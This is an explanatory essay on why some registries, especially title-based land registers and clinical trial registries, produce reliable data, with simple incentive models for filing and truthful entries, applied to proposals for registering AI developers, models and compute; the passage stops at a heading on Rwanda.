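# Why some registries produce reliable data, and what that implies for registering AI models and compute

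## The two kinds of registry and how to judge their data

A registry, or register, is an official or shared list of things or people, kept for others to consult. Governments keep registries of such things as land, companies, food factories, chemicals, medical devices and nuclear material. The person or body that must make an entry, or that benefits from one, is the registrant. Some registries are reliable enough for banks to lend against. The land register of England and Wales supports more than £1.66 trillion of lending secured on property, according to HM Land Registry's *About us* page. Nominal registries exist in law, and may even be full, but their entries give users little reliable information. Governments have begun to register AI developers, and researchers have proposed registries of AI models and of the chips that train them. The usefulness of these registries will depend a good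 deal on what reasons registrants have to file, and to file truthfully.

### A house, a drug trial and an AI model

Suppose someone buys a house in England. HM Land Registry, the government body that keeps the land register, comes into the purchase twice. Before the sale it supplies information about who owns the property, and after the sale it enters the new owner and any mortgage, as HM Land Registry's *My new property is not registered yet* (2023) explains. The later step is more than paperwork. Under section 27 of the *Land Registration Act 2002*, a transfer of registered land "does not operate at law until the relevant registration requirements are met". The buyer may have paid in full and collected the keys, but legal ownership waits on the register. (In practice HM Land Registry treats the property as legally the buyer's from the moment it receives the application, so a slow queue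 does not leave the buyer without a house.)

A company that tests a new drug on patients faces two separate demands to list the trial on a public registry. Most American researchers use ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government runs. US law requires the trials it covers to register within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, wants trials registered earlier, at or before the time the first patient consents. Penalties under the law can include fines of up to $10,000 a day and the loss of federal health funding, while the editors just refuse to publish, according to a slide presentation by COGR, an association of American research universities.

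The third registrant is a company that trains a large AI model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its section *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars any "large frontier developer" from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, main address, New York offices, larger owners and three contacts, but does not describe any of its models. A state office publishes the list of companies that have filed, and may impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened.

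Model registration means listing AI systems themselves, whereas New York registers their developers. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a central database to which developers would report each qualifying model before public release, with its size, its training data, its safety test results and the computing work, or compute, used to train it. Compute registration means listing specialised chips, or the data centres that house them, with their owners and locations. Both kinds of registry need a size threshold. For models, it is usually set in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). According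 to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final text brought some key definitions into line with California's law. At full speed, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach 10^26. Training compute appeals to legislators because it tends to rise with a model's abilities and developers can estimate it in advance, though it is only a proxy for those abilities. For hardware, the natural measure is operations per second.

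### What an entry changes for the registrant

In a rights-conferring registry, such as the land register, an entry creates, protects or proves a right that others must respect. According to the official notes to the *Land Registration Act 2002*, registrable transactions, once on the register, "confer a legal estate". At the other end of the spectrum, filing with a notification-only registry informs an authority but doesn't change what the registrant may do or own. The American legal duty to register a clinical trial comes close to this, because a sponsor that files on time avoids penalties but gains nothing else.

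The journals' rule is an example of conditional registration, which fits neither description. Registrants must file an entry before they can get a separate benefit, such as publication or permission to operate. An entry on ClinicalTrials.gov gives a researcher no right to publish, but researchers badly want to publish, and editors ask for the entry first. Conditional registration can give registrants as strong a reason to file as a legal right does. It is more fragile, though, because someone other than the registry controls the benefit and may stop asking for the entry or never look at it closely.

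The drug trial also shows that these labels describe rules more than databases. The same entry can satisfy both the statute, which requires only notification, and the editors, who make publication depend on it. Real registers are often mixed in this way. Malberti (2013), in *The Different Dimensions of Recordation and Registration*, considers a related distinction, between registers that only store documents and registers that settle who holds a right, and finds that many public registers combine features of both. He was commenting on the economist Arruñada, who separates contractual registries, which support private dealings and are used mainly by courts, from administrative ones, which serve the government. Arruñada argues that the two are costly to combine in one institution. If that is right, a government cannot assume that a list it built for its own information will also serve as a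 basis for private rights.

New York's AI rule is hard to classify. On its face it is a severe form of conditional registration, because a developer without a current statement may not develop or deploy at all. Yet the sanctions that the section itself names are financial. A large frontier developer by definition has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates, so a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, is less than 0.1% of its revenue. The attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation when a developer fails to transmit a document that the Act requires, which arguably includes this one. A company that looked only at the money could treat the prohibition as a notification duty that it can pay to ignore. Most companies of that size probably would not, because openly breaching a statute worries investors, insurers and customers. Much of the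 pressure to comply therefore comes from those parties rather than from the penalties.

### Coverage, accuracy and currency

Anyone who wants to know whether a registry is any good needs at least three numbers.

Coverage is the share of what should be on a registry that is actually there. HM Land Registry's register holds more than 27 million titles, which cover over 90% of the land in England and Wales. Much of the rest is missing because nothing has triggered the duty to register it. According to the government's guide *Registering land or property with HM Land Registry*, the triggers include buying, inheriting or mortgaging a property, so a property may be missing if the same person has owned it since before 1990 and has not mortgaged it since. Coverage is easy to measure for land because the total area is known. Nobody has an equally firm count of all the drug trials under way or all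 the large training runs, so a long list of either can look complete even when many entries are missing.

Accuracy is the share of entries that were true when the registrant made them. But an entry can be true and still useless. The ICMJE's *Clinical Trials* policy therefore treats a registration as inadequate if any of 24 required fields is missing or contains uninformative text. That seems the right approach for any registry, because a field that reads "various" should not earn credit for being correct. A registry can also be deliberately imprecise. The plans on the land register show only general boundaries, not the exact legal line between two gardens. This limits what the register covers but does not make it less accurate.

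Currency is the share of entries that are still true. Entries go out of date when companies move or change owners, or when developers retrain their models. New York requires a new statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the reported information changes materially. McKernon and colleagues would have developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. In both schemes, the fixed interval is a backstop that limits how long an entry can stay wrong after an unnoticed change, provided that registrants check before they confirm.

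The three shortfalls compound. Take 1,000 things that ought to be registered, with coverage of 90%, accuracy of 80% and currency of 70%:

| Step | Left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| On the registry | 900 |
| Entry true when made | 720 |
| Entry still true today | 504 |

A registry with three respectable-looking scores describes about half of its population correctly. This calculation must define currency as the share of initially true entries that are still true, so that entries that were false from the start are not counted against the registry twice.

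Multiplying also assumes that the three figures are independent. They usually come from separate studies, and the failures may well cluster. If the registrants who file carelessly are the same ones who never report changes, the errors overlap and as many as 630 of the 1,000 could be correctly described. If the errors overlap as little as possible, the number drops to 450. Coverage can also be uneven. A registry that misses the tenth of developers with the most to hide may fail at the job the government set it up to do, whereas missing a random tenth would be a nuisance to its users.

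Which number matters most depends on the user. Someone looking up one house cares whether that entry is right, and in the example the chance of that is 56%, regardless of coverage. A regulator who wants to know whether anyone is training a dangerous model cares first about what is missing from the registry.

### When it pays to file, and when it pays to be truthful

The usual starting point for thinking about compliance is the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974). It assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected utility of doing so exceeds the utility they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motivation as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. Becker includes tax evasion and traffic violations under "crime", so the model can also cover a missed filing.

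Applied to a registry, this gives a simple model of two decisions. The first is whether to file at all. Let B be the benefit that depends on having an entry, C the cost of filing, F the penalty for not filing and p the chance of incurring it. A registrant who files ends up with B − C. One who stays away can expect to lose pF. So filing pays when

B + pF > C

Suppose filing costs a company $5,000, the penalty for not filing is $100,000, and the chance of incurring it is 2%. If registration brings no benefit, the company won't file, because the expected penalty is only $2,000. It would file if the government raised the chance of a penalty above 5% or the penalty above $250,000. It would also file, with no change in enforcement, if someone attached a benefit worth a little over $3,000 to registration.

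The cost C includes more than staff time. McKernon and colleagues point out that registering may also expose AI developers to further regulation, which gives them a reason to avoid it, and treat the leaking of trade secrets as a separate risk. For a developer with something to conceal, C could be very large. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, expect most compliance to come from people who mean no harm. They see this as useful because failing to register would itself be a reason to scrutinize a developer. This works only if the government can find unregistered developers some other way.

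The second decision is whether the entry will be true. Let E be the extra cost of telling the truth, which includes the work of getting the facts right and the commercial harm of revealing them. Let q be the chance that a false entry loses its maker the benefit, r the chance of a penalty for falsehood and G the size of that penalty. A truthful filer gets B − C − E. A false filer can expect B − C, less qB and rG. Truth pays when

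qB + rG > E

B appears at full value in the first inequality but is multiplied by q in the second, so a registry can attract nearly every company it is meant to cover and still collect false data. Suppose a company needs a registry entry to obtain a permit worth $1 million. Filing costs $5,000, and an honest entry costs $30,000 more. One false entry in a hundred leads to the loss of the permit, and there is no other penalty. The company will file, since the benefit is 200 times the cost. It will also file falsely, because lying saves $30,000 and carries an expected loss of only $10,000. Doubling the value of the permit would raise that expected loss to $20,000, which is still less than the saving.

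A smaller benefit can also damage the data by attracting false entries from registrants who would otherwise have stayed away. If the permit were worth $20,000, an honest entry costing $35,000 would not be worth making, but a false one costing $5,000 would. Coverage would increase, but the average quality of entries would fall.

A large B is still useful because it reduces the amount of checking needed. In the $1 million case, telling the truth becomes the better choice once q passes 3%, and if the permit were worth $10 million, 0.3% would be enough. But if q is zero, no benefit is large enough. For q to be above zero, someone has to discover that the entry is false, and someone has to take the benefit away. A journal editor can see at a glance that a field is blank, but finding out that a completed field is untrue takes far more work. Hadfield and colleagues propose a way to take the benefit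 away. They would make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, which makes B very large, and would strike developers off the registry for inadequate or deceptive disclosures, though someone would still have to discover the deception.

Penalties have a similar problem. New York charges the same $1,000 a day for a missing statement and for uncorrected false information, so F and G accrue at the same rate. But when the likely registrants are a few well-known companies, anyone can notice a name missing from a published list, while a false statement about ownership is found only if somebody checks it. Because r is then lower than p, a company risks less by filing a poor entry than by filing none.

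The model leaves out a good deal. It includes money but not attitudes to risk, and it ignores the many firms that comply because the law requires it. It treats the decisions separately, although a registrant who already plans to lie would discount B by q when deciding whether to file. Many false entries are mistakes, which the model can handle only by treating care as part of E. Doubling p also has the same effect in the model as doubling F. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of conviction deters more than the severity of the punishment, and adds that none of the prominent theories of the time helped explain it.

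A registrant whose circumstances have changed must decide again whether to file, with less reason to do so than the first time. Updating the entry again takes time or money, but if the original entry has already delivered its benefit, B may be close to zero for the update. The only remaining reasons to update are then the prospect of a penalty or of needing the register again.

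## Land registration that gives the owner a legal right

Governments keep public records of land ownership in two main ways. Under deeds recording, an office stores the documents by which people transfer land and leaves users to work out who owns a parcel. Under title registration, the register establishes who the owner is. France and the United States mostly record deeds, while England and Wales register titles. Owners have good reasons to file under either system, but the systems differ more in who checks the filing and who pays if it is wrong.

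### One sale under two systems

Suppose Ruth sells a house to Tom, who borrows most of the price from a bank. Neither Ruth nor Tom knows that a fraudster forged an earlier deed thirty years ago, or that the true owner's daughter has begun asking about the house.

In a recording system, Tom's lawyer or a title company reads back through the old deeds to check that each seller owned what they sold. After the sale, Tom files his deed at the public office and the bank files its mortgage. The office dates and indexes the documents but doesn't rule on whether they are valid, so filing mainly gives Tom priority over later filings. Courts settle conflicts by the date of filing, as Arruñada and Garoupa explain in *The Choice of Titling System in Land* (2005). If Ruth dishonestly sells the house again next week, Tom's claim beats the second buyer's. He can still lose to the daughter, because Ruth could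 not sell him something she never owned. The economists Miceli and Sirmans write in *The Economics of Land Transfer and Title Insurance* (1995) that American law generally gives the land to an earlier owner with a legitimate claim. Current owners frequently buy title insurance for that reason, though it would only compensate Tom for losing the house, not let him keep it.

In England, Tom's lawyer reads one current entry instead of a chain of deeds. After the sale, the lawyer sends the transfer and the mortgage to HM Land Registry, which checks them before it changes the register. According to the official notes to the *Land Registration Act 2002*, the register then sets out the current title in one place, and the government guarantees it. The best-known form of title registration is Torrens title, which Robert Torrens introduced in South Australia in 1858, according to the Encyclopedia of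 Chicago's *Torrens Title*. Under the textbook version, Tom would keep the house and the daughter would receive compensation. English law does not always divide the land and the money that way, but someone who loses by a mistake in the register can generally claim compensation from the state.

### Legal effect

Parliament first offered English landowners voluntary title registration in 1862, and again in 1875, but few registered. An Act of 1897 made registration compulsory for dealings in the County of London, and governments gradually extended the rule until it covered all of England and Wales in December 1990. Arruñada (2017) observes in *How to Make Land Titling More Rational* that private titling had lasted for centuries in England, even though its American colonies adopted deeds recording early on and its Australian colonies adopted title registration.

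Section 4 of the *Land Registration Act 2002* lists the events that make registration compulsory for unregistered land. Besides the purchases, inheritances and mortgages already mentioned, they include gifts, transfers under a court order and the grant of a lease of more than seven years. The responsible owner must apply within two months of the event, although the registrar can allow longer for a good reason. If nobody applies in time after a sale, the transfer of the legal estate becomes void and legal ownership returns to the seller, who holds the property on trust for the buyer. The buyer does not lose the house, but must pay for the transfer to be done again and would have trouble selling or mortgaging the house in the meantime. Land already on the register has no grace period, because under section 27 a transfer has no legal effect until it is registered.

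This sanction applies automatically, without an inspector. A government that fines people for not filing must first find out who they are, but here anyone who later buys the land from the buyer or lends against it will discover the omission. In the terms of the earlier model, p is close to 1. The sanction deters people only if they need legal ownership for something, which helps to explain why later transfers of titled land go unregistered in some countries.

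Land registration has also spread slowly. The notes to the Act estimated in 2002 that perhaps one-fifth of freehold titles were still unregistered. Owners made another 67,490 applications for first registration in 2025-26, according to HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). More than 160 years after the first Act, coverage is high but not complete. Some form of registered title was available throughout that time, so the benefit alone was not enough to fill the register. Coverage seems to have become high because registration was made compulsory at sale, when the buyer had a lawyer at work and a good deal of money at stake.

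When legal effect depends on an entry in the register, the registry's delays become legal problems. The buyer's interest is safe while the application waits, but the seller remains the legal owner until HM Land Registry makes the entry. Lawyers call this period the registration gap. Estates Gazette's *A break notice was invalid* describes a 2018 High Court case in which a notice to end a ten-year business lease early failed because it was served during the gap. The lease was halfway through its term, and the rent was £219,575 a year. Half of all applications to change the register now take eight days or less, but 587,000 were outstanding in March 2026, and the slowest had been waiting for about nine months or more.

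### Priority between rival claims

A buyer needs to know more than who owns the house. A neighbour may have a covenant that forbids a second storey, or an earlier lender may still have a mortgage on the house. The Act's *Part 3 Dispositions of registered land* sets out which of these claims survive a sale. By default, they all do. But a buyer who gives value and registers takes priority over any existing interest that is unprotected at the time of registration. Interest holders usually protect their claims with an entry on the register. If the neighbour has no entry for the covenant, the buyer can probably build a second storey. If the house had been a gift, the new owner would still be bound by the covenant, because the exception covers only people who gave something in return.

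As a result, many different people maintain the register. The neighbour files the covenant and the bank files the mortgage because each would lose by leaving it out. HM Land Registry does not have to search for these claims or rely on Ruth, who would rather sell a house without them, to report them. Priority by date creates much the same incentive in a deeds office, where it gets documents filed promptly but does not make them valid.

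### Why someone must protect people outside the deal

Arruñada's account of land registries starts from the fact that property rights, unusually, bind everyone. If Ruth sells a mortgaged house to Tom, the mortgage remains on the house, although Tom never agreed to it. This helps the lender but is risky for Tom, who may be unable to discover the mortgage. A law that let honest buyers keep whatever they bought would shift Tom's risk to lenders and owners who had no part in the sale and perhaps did not know about it.

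The solution is to get the consent of everyone whose rights the deal affects, which is impossible while rights are hidden. Modern legal systems therefore enforce rights against everyone only if their holders make the rights, or the documents behind them, public. Under recording, the buyer can then find the other right holders and buy them out, but doesn't have to and may miss some. Under registration, Arruñada and Garoupa write, the registrar acts "in a quasi-judicial capacity" and enters a new right only if it damages no other rights or the holders of those rights agree. The law can treat an entry as conclusive only because the registrar has made this check. If the office entered whatever buyers and sellers brought to it and the courts upheld the entry, owners could lose their land through deals they hadn't noticed.

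When land is first registered in England, the registrar must judge how good the title is. A title can be graded "absolute", the best grade, if a competent professional could properly advise a willing buyer to accept it. The registrar may overlook a defect that is unlikely to disturb the owner, and can give a lower grade, "qualified" or "possessory", when the evidence is weaker. The register therefore shows who holds a title and how good the evidence for it was. Few notification-only registries try to show the quality of the evidence.

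HM Land Registry checks later changes less thoroughly, but it still finds many faulty applications, even from professionals with a strong interest in a valid entry. It typically sends about 800,000 requests a year for missing or corrected information, against 4.6 million applications to change the register. This is roughly one request for every six applications, although some applications receive several. Many of the errors are avoidable, and the requests cost the property sector an estimated £17 million a year.

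### Opposed interests

The registry gets help from the fact that the people in a sale want different things. Ruth wants the money and would be happy to say nothing about an old mortgage. Tom wants a title free of such claims. His bank wants its own mortgage on the register, ahead of any other lender's, and will not release the loan until a lawyer has looked into the title. The old lender won't give up its entry until somebody repays it. A false statement that helps one of them therefore tends to hurt another, who has a lawyer and a reason to object. The earlier model used q for the chance that a false entry loses its maker the benefit, and in land much of q comes from these rivals rather than from the government. (Whether anyone is in a similar position towards an AI model is much less clear.)

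HM Land Registry also involves owners who are not selling. More than 900,000 people have accounts with its free Property Alert service, which notifies them when someone applies to change the entry for a property they are watching. HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025) describes a mortgage application for a property whose owner lived elsewhere. The owner said they had not made the application, and the registry cancelled it.

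Rivalry between the parties helps keep a register accurate only on the facts they dispute. Neither Ruth nor her bank has much reason to care who really owns or controls a company that buys the house, so they can't be relied on to catch a false answer given to the UK's separate register of overseas owners.

### The state pays for mistakes

Schedule 8 of the *Land Registration Act 2002* entitles people to compensation (indemnity) from the registrar if they suffer loss because of a mistake in the register or its correction. The official notes list eight grounds, including mistakes in official searches and copies and the loss of lodged documents. HM Land Registry can owe compensation even when it has done nothing wrong, because errors caused by other people's fraud also count.

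In the *Swift v Land Registrar judgment* (2015), the Court of Appeal decided how far this guarantee extended. Somebody had forged a mortgage on Mrs Rani's home, and the lender, Swift, had registered it in good faith. HM Land Registry cancelled the mortgage but refused to compensate Swift. It argued that because Mrs Rani lived in the house, her right to set the forgery aside had always outranked the mortgage, so Swift had lost nothing of value. The High Court found Swift entitled to full indemnity, as Solicitors Journal's *Faith and understanding* reports, and the Court of Appeal agreed. Mrs Rani kept her house free of the mortgage, and the state bore the lender's loss. The law firm Walker Morris welcomed the decision, saying that indemnities had been hard to obtain and that the guarantee had been "a somewhat empty promise".

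The sums are small. HM Land Registry paid £2.44 million on 775 claims in 2025-26. It had paid £1.62 million on 745 claims the year before and £2.24 million on 655 claims in 2023-24, according to HM Land Registry's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). The audited accounts give different totals for the money drawn from the indemnity provision, £1.6 million in 2025-26 and £6.0 million in 2024-25, so the yearly figures are good only as an order of magnitude. Even the highest of them is about 1.5% of that year's income. The payments for 2025-26 divide as follows:

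| Cause | Claims paid | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and forgery | 5 | 38.2% |
| Errors in or omissions from register entries | 80 | 37.3% |
| Extent of the registered land | 77 | 14.8% |
| Lost documents and administrative errors | 252 | 4.9% |
| Errors in filed extracts | 341 | 3.4% |
| Other | 20 | 1.4% |

The 775 claims are an unreliable measure of how many of the 27 million titles contain mistakes. The count is too high because most of the claims concern lost papers and faulty extracts rather than the register's main contents. It is also too low, because an error produces a claim only if someone notices it and loses money by it, and because the count leaves out 278 further claims that ended without any payment. HM Land Registry sets aside £33.7 million for claims it expects from unreported errors already in the register, and states that the number of such errors is unknown.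 Its published quality target measures improvement in new entries (11.7% in 2025-26), not how many of them are wrong.

The best evidence for the register's accuracy is that a body that must pay for mistakes has paid little, in a market where property is worth nearly £9 trillion. I would expect a registry without such a liability to produce less information about its errors, because nobody would have a reason to report them or add them up.

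### What the guarantee does not cover

Some rights bind a buyer without appearing on the register. Under Schedule 3 of the *Land Registration Act 2002*, these include most leases of up to seven years, many rights of way, public rights, and the interests of people who actually occupy the property. A buyer who relied only on the register could therefore find a tenant with a right to stay. An occupier's interest does not bind the buyer in some cases, for example if a reasonably careful inspection would not have revealed the occupation and the buyer did not know of the interest. Parliament shortened the list in 2002, partly so that lawyers could investigate titles online, but registering every short tenancy would cost far more than telling buyers to inspect the property.

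Planning conditions, tree preservation orders and similar restrictions are recorded in separate local registers. HM Land Registry is merging these into one register, and by March 2026 it had added those of 147 of the 331 local authorities. It has postponed completion to March 2029 to put data quality ahead of speed.

The general boundaries on the plans are another weak point. Disputes and mistakes about the extent of registered land led to 77 paid claims in 2025-26, with legal costs almost as large as the losses.

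Fraud is harder to judge because nobody knows how many forgeries are still undiscovered, and claims can take many years to arrive. An entry that confers ownership or supports a loan is worth forging, so its legal effect attracts dishonest applicants as well as honest ones. HM Land Registry stopped 63 fraudulent registrations in 2025-26 and paid five claims for fraud, the largest being £580,183 for a forged transfer of a whole property. The *Land Registration Act 2002* lets the registrar recover an indemnity from the fraudster, but all recoveries in 2025-26 came to £112,192, less than 5% of the payments.

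HM Land Registry has 7,193 employees and spent £476 million on day-to-day running in 2025-26, or nearly £18 for each title on the register. Users pay for this through fees. Most of the money goes on staff and systems that process applications, answer searches and keep mistakes rare, and only a tiny part goes on compensation.

### When a cheaper system is better

Arruñada and Garoupa ask whether the extra security is worth the extra cost. In their model an owner can keep the title private (with the deeds in a drawer, say), record it or register it. Let V be the value of the land without any doubt about ownership. Rival claims and the trouble they cause reduce that value by an expected fraction θ, which is largest for private titles and smallest for registered ones. Recording costs R and registration costs more, Q. The land is then worth

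- (1 − θ₀)V if the title stays private
- (1 − θ₁)V − R if the owner records it
- (1 − θ₂)V − Q if the owner registers it

Owners of cheap land stay private and owners of expensive land want registration, because the savings grow with the value of the land and the fees do not. Suppose, with invented figures, that owners expect to lose 6% of the land's value under privacy, 2% under recording and 1% under registration, and that the fee is £400 for recording and £2,000 for registration. Recording then costs less overall than privacy once land is worth more than £10,000, since 4% of £10,000 is £400. Registration costs less than privacy above £40,000 and less than recording above £160,000.

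| Value of land | Only recording on offer | Only registration on offer | Both on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under £10,000 | Private | Private | Private |
| £10,000 to £40,000 | Record | Private | Record |
| £40,000 to £160,000 | Record | Register | Record |
| Over £160,000 | Record | Register | Register |

When a government replaces recording with registration, the owners in the bottom row benefit. Those in the third row pay more for the added protection than it is worth to them. Those in the second row leave the public system, so the stricter registry has fewer but better entries. Whether a country gains overall depends on how much of its land is valuable. Registration becomes more worthwhile as land becomes more expensive, and Arruñada and Garoupa suggest that this may explain why developed countries have generally moved towards it.

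This is a theoretical result, and it assumes that owners are free not to register. English law requires registration at the next sale, which keeps cheap land on the register but makes its owners pay the fee. Arruñada and Garoupa report that fees commonly rise with the value of the property, which reduces the burden on these owners. They also argue that fees should exceed the cost of the service, because owners tend to buy more protection than society needs. When an owner loses land to another claimant, part of that loss is the claimant's gain, so society loses less than the owner does.

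### Two systems in Cook County

A fire in 1871 destroyed the land records of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. An 1897 state law let owners there choose Torrens registration, which ran alongside the existing system until 1996. To enter the Torrens register, an owner had to go through a court proceeding that determined who owned the land. After that, anyone could quickly learn the state of the title from the certificate.

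In *Title Systems and Land Values*, Miceli, Munneke and colleagues (2002) used this overlap to study how each system affects land prices. In their model, land value depends on the risk of a rival claim and the costs of a sale, and land should be worth more under Torrens if everything else is equal. But owners in Cook County chose their system, and those with doubtful titles had more reason to go to court than those with clean ones. Torrens land might then sell for less because of its unclear history, and a simple comparison of prices would wrongly attribute the difference to the register. Miceli, Munneke and colleagues therefore argue that any such comparison must control for how owners chose their system.

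*A Question of Title* (Miceli, Munneke and colleagues, 2008), a follow-up by the same economists, examined commercial and industrial property. It found that parcels did sort between the two systems as the theory predicts. The published version stresses that a title system's effect on a property's value depends on that property's risk of a claim and on the costs of using the system.

The sorting result is evidence that owners weigh benefits against costs when they decide whether to register. It provides little information about how many entries in either system were correct, which designers of other registries would most like to know. Arruñada and Garoupa cite the 2002 study and two from the 1970s as part of the "scant" evidence that registration costs more than recording and leaves owners with a smaller risk of losing their land. No study of this kind can separate the effect of the legal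 right from the effects of the court examination and state guarantee that came with it.

Sorting also helps explain why voluntary title registration largely failed in the United States. Owners had to pay for the court proceeding immediately, while much of the benefit would come at later sales. Recording was still available, and with title insurance it was good enough for most people. The few who registered had to cover the fixed costs of a whole registry. Owners with defective titles were likely to be the most eager to register, which would strain a compensation fund. Arruñada and Garoupa note that a register goes bankrupt if it has to compensate too many people, and that many American jurisdictions abolished their Torrens registers in this way.

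They also warn against treating Cook County as a fair test of title registration, because running it alongside recording created problems that neither system has alone. I think they are right, and England's experience supports this. Its voluntary registers also attracted few titles. Compulsory registration changed that by bringing in sound titles along with doubtful ones, so the many owners who would never make a claim helped pay for the few who did.

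## Keeping the land record current after the first entry

Owners sell, divorce, divide their plots and die, so even a land register that starts out complete and correct will become inaccurate unless someone reports these changes. Conferring a legal right is not enough to ensure that they are reported. Evidence from Argentina, Peru and Rwanda shows that many new owners do not report them, even though they risk losing that right, and even where their families struggled for years to get a first title.

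### First registration and later changes

Governments often carry out first registration themselves, district by district, at little or no cost to owners. *Land Policies for Resilient and Equitable Growth in Africa* (Deininger and Goyal, 2024) describes how Rwanda did it. Trained local people marked the boundaries of each parcel on satellite images while neighbours and local officials watched. The results then went on public display for at least a month so that anyone could object. The campaign registered more than ten million parcels within a few years, for less than $6 each.

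Later changes come one at a time, and no official arrives to record them. The owner has to know that a new entry is due, collect the papers, find an office or a notary, and pay. The benefit is often smaller too. A first title can end a family's fear of eviction, whereas a son who inherits his mother's house may already live in it, and the whole street knows it is his. In terms of the earlier model, C goes up while B goes down. (Developers who retrain a registered AI model will face a similar choice.)

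### Buenos Aires, twenty years on

In 1981 about 1,800 families occupied unused land south of Buenos Aires. Three years later the province passed a law to buy out the landowners and give the families titles. Some landowners accepted the government's offer and others went to court, so some families received titles in 1989 or 1991, some in 1998, and some not at all. The economists Galiani and Schargrodsky found that titles led families to improve their houses more and made their children twice as likely to finish secondary school.

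Galiani and Schargrodsky (2016), in *The Deregularization of Land Titles*, asked whether the titles still named the right people. In late 2010 they surveyed a random sample of 368 parcels for which the government had offered titles. They asked who really owned each parcel and compared the answers with the province's ownership records. The owner was still the same in 232 cases. The other 136 divide as follows:

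| Reason for the change | Parcels | Legally documented | Not documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 72 | 10 | 62 |
| Divorce or separation | 23 | 6 | 17 |
| Other change within the family | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Purchase | 33 | 13 | 20 |
| Squatting | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 136 | 30 | 106 |

Owners had not registered 78% of the changes. As a result, 29% of all sampled parcels had the wrong legal owner 12 to 21 years after the families received their titles.

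The likely reason is cost. Local lawyers put the cost of a legal purchase at $3,184, a divorce at $2,440 and an inheritance at $2,300, while the average household earned about $440 a month. A local estate agent estimated that houses with legal title sold for about 20% more, or roughly $2,300 on an average parcel worth about $11,700. A buyer would pay more for the paperwork than it added to the price of the house. An heir would roughly break even, and might have to pay again after the next death or divorce.

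An outdated entry can trap people. One resident, Griselda, lives on a plot still registered to her dead mother-in-law, because her husband could not afford the inheritance process. The couple later separated over his violence, but they can't afford a divorce, and they can't legally split the plot or its sale value. He lives in a room at the back and still sometimes hits her.

Galiani and Schargrodsky model registration as a question of when to pay. Let v be the yearly value of living in a home with full title, r the interest rate and c the one-off cost of registering. The home is then worth v/r. Without registration the household enjoys only a fraction p of v, and p falls over time as witnesses and documents become harder to find. Waiting another year saves rc in interest and loses (1 − p)v in security. The household registers when the two are equal, which happens when

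1 − p = c ÷ (v/r)

The right-hand side is the cost of registration as a share of the home's value. With the Buenos Aires figures, it is about 27% for a purchase and 20% for an inheritance. A buyer would put off registering until the lack of a title had reduced the benefit of living there by more than a quarter. By then the documents needed to register might be gone.

The model assumes that p falls to zero, so everyone eventually registers. If the risk stopped growing, some households would never register. This may be more likely for heirs than for buyers. Galiani and Schargrodsky suggest that transfers within a family carry less risk, which would fit the very low rate of registration after deaths.

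The study cannot prove that cost was the cause, because all the families faced much the same legal costs. The law also banned sales for ten years after titling, which may have kept some buyers from registering when they bought, but the ban does not explain the 62 unregistered inheritances.

Argentina's full title registration may be too expensive for land this cheap. Galiani and Schargrodsky use Arruñada and Garoupa's theory to argue that many of these families would have used a cheaper deeds recording system if one had been available. They also suggest that law students and paralegals could help run a simple local registry.

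### How quickly entries go out of date

Suppose that every entry is correct at the start, 5% of parcels change hands each year, and half of those transfers go unregistered. Each year 2.5% of the correct entries become wrong and 97.5% survive. After ten years the share still current is

0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.776

or about 78%. The result depends heavily on how many transfers owners register:

| Transfers that go unregistered | Entries current after 10 years | After 20 years |
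|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 78% | 60% |
| 78%, as in Buenos Aires | 67% | 45% |
| 100% | 60% | 36% |

The calculation assumes that every parcel is equally likely to change owners in any year, whatever its history, and that every new owner is equally likely to register. If the same few parcels are sold repeatedly, fewer entries become wrong, because another sale can't add to the number of wrong entries if that parcel's entry is already wrong.

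It also assumes that a wrong entry stays wrong. If the next registered sale always corrected it, 80% of entries would be current after ten years, and the share would level off at 50% rather than fall towards zero. But an unregistered transfer makes the next one harder to register, because the seller is not the owner on the register.

The Buenos Aires figures fit this pattern of steady decay quite well. After 12 years, 25% of the 1998 titles were out of date, as were 33% of the 1989 and 1991 titles after about 20 years. Both figures imply that between 2% and 2.5% of the remaining correct entries became outdated each year. New owners in the two groups were about equally likely to register, so the older titles were more often out of date because more of the parcels had changed hands.

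### Peru abolishes its simpler system

Peru ran a streamlined registration system for poor residents alongside its titling programme, then abolished it. In *Reverting to Informality*, Gutierrez and Molina (2020) used the abolition as a natural experiment to study whether cost keeps people from registering. They document unregistered transactions in Peru's urban slums and conclude that costly and burdensome registration rules can push titled properties back out of the formal system.

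This is better evidence about cause than the Buenos Aires survey, because the rules changed while the residents stayed the same. But it does not isolate the effect of the fee. According to the 2016 version of Gutierrez and Molina's study, Peru ended a whole system designed for the poor, so the change may have affected the amount of paperwork as well as the fee.

Fees may be only part of the explanation in Peru. The Lincoln Institute's *To Have & To Hold* describes a family whose children spent the equivalent of tens of thousands of dollars building apartments on top of their parents' house. They own the apartments by verbal agreement. People who can spend that much could probably afford some paperwork, but relatives who trust each other may see no need for it until they fall out or a parent dies.

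### Rwanda after its national campaign

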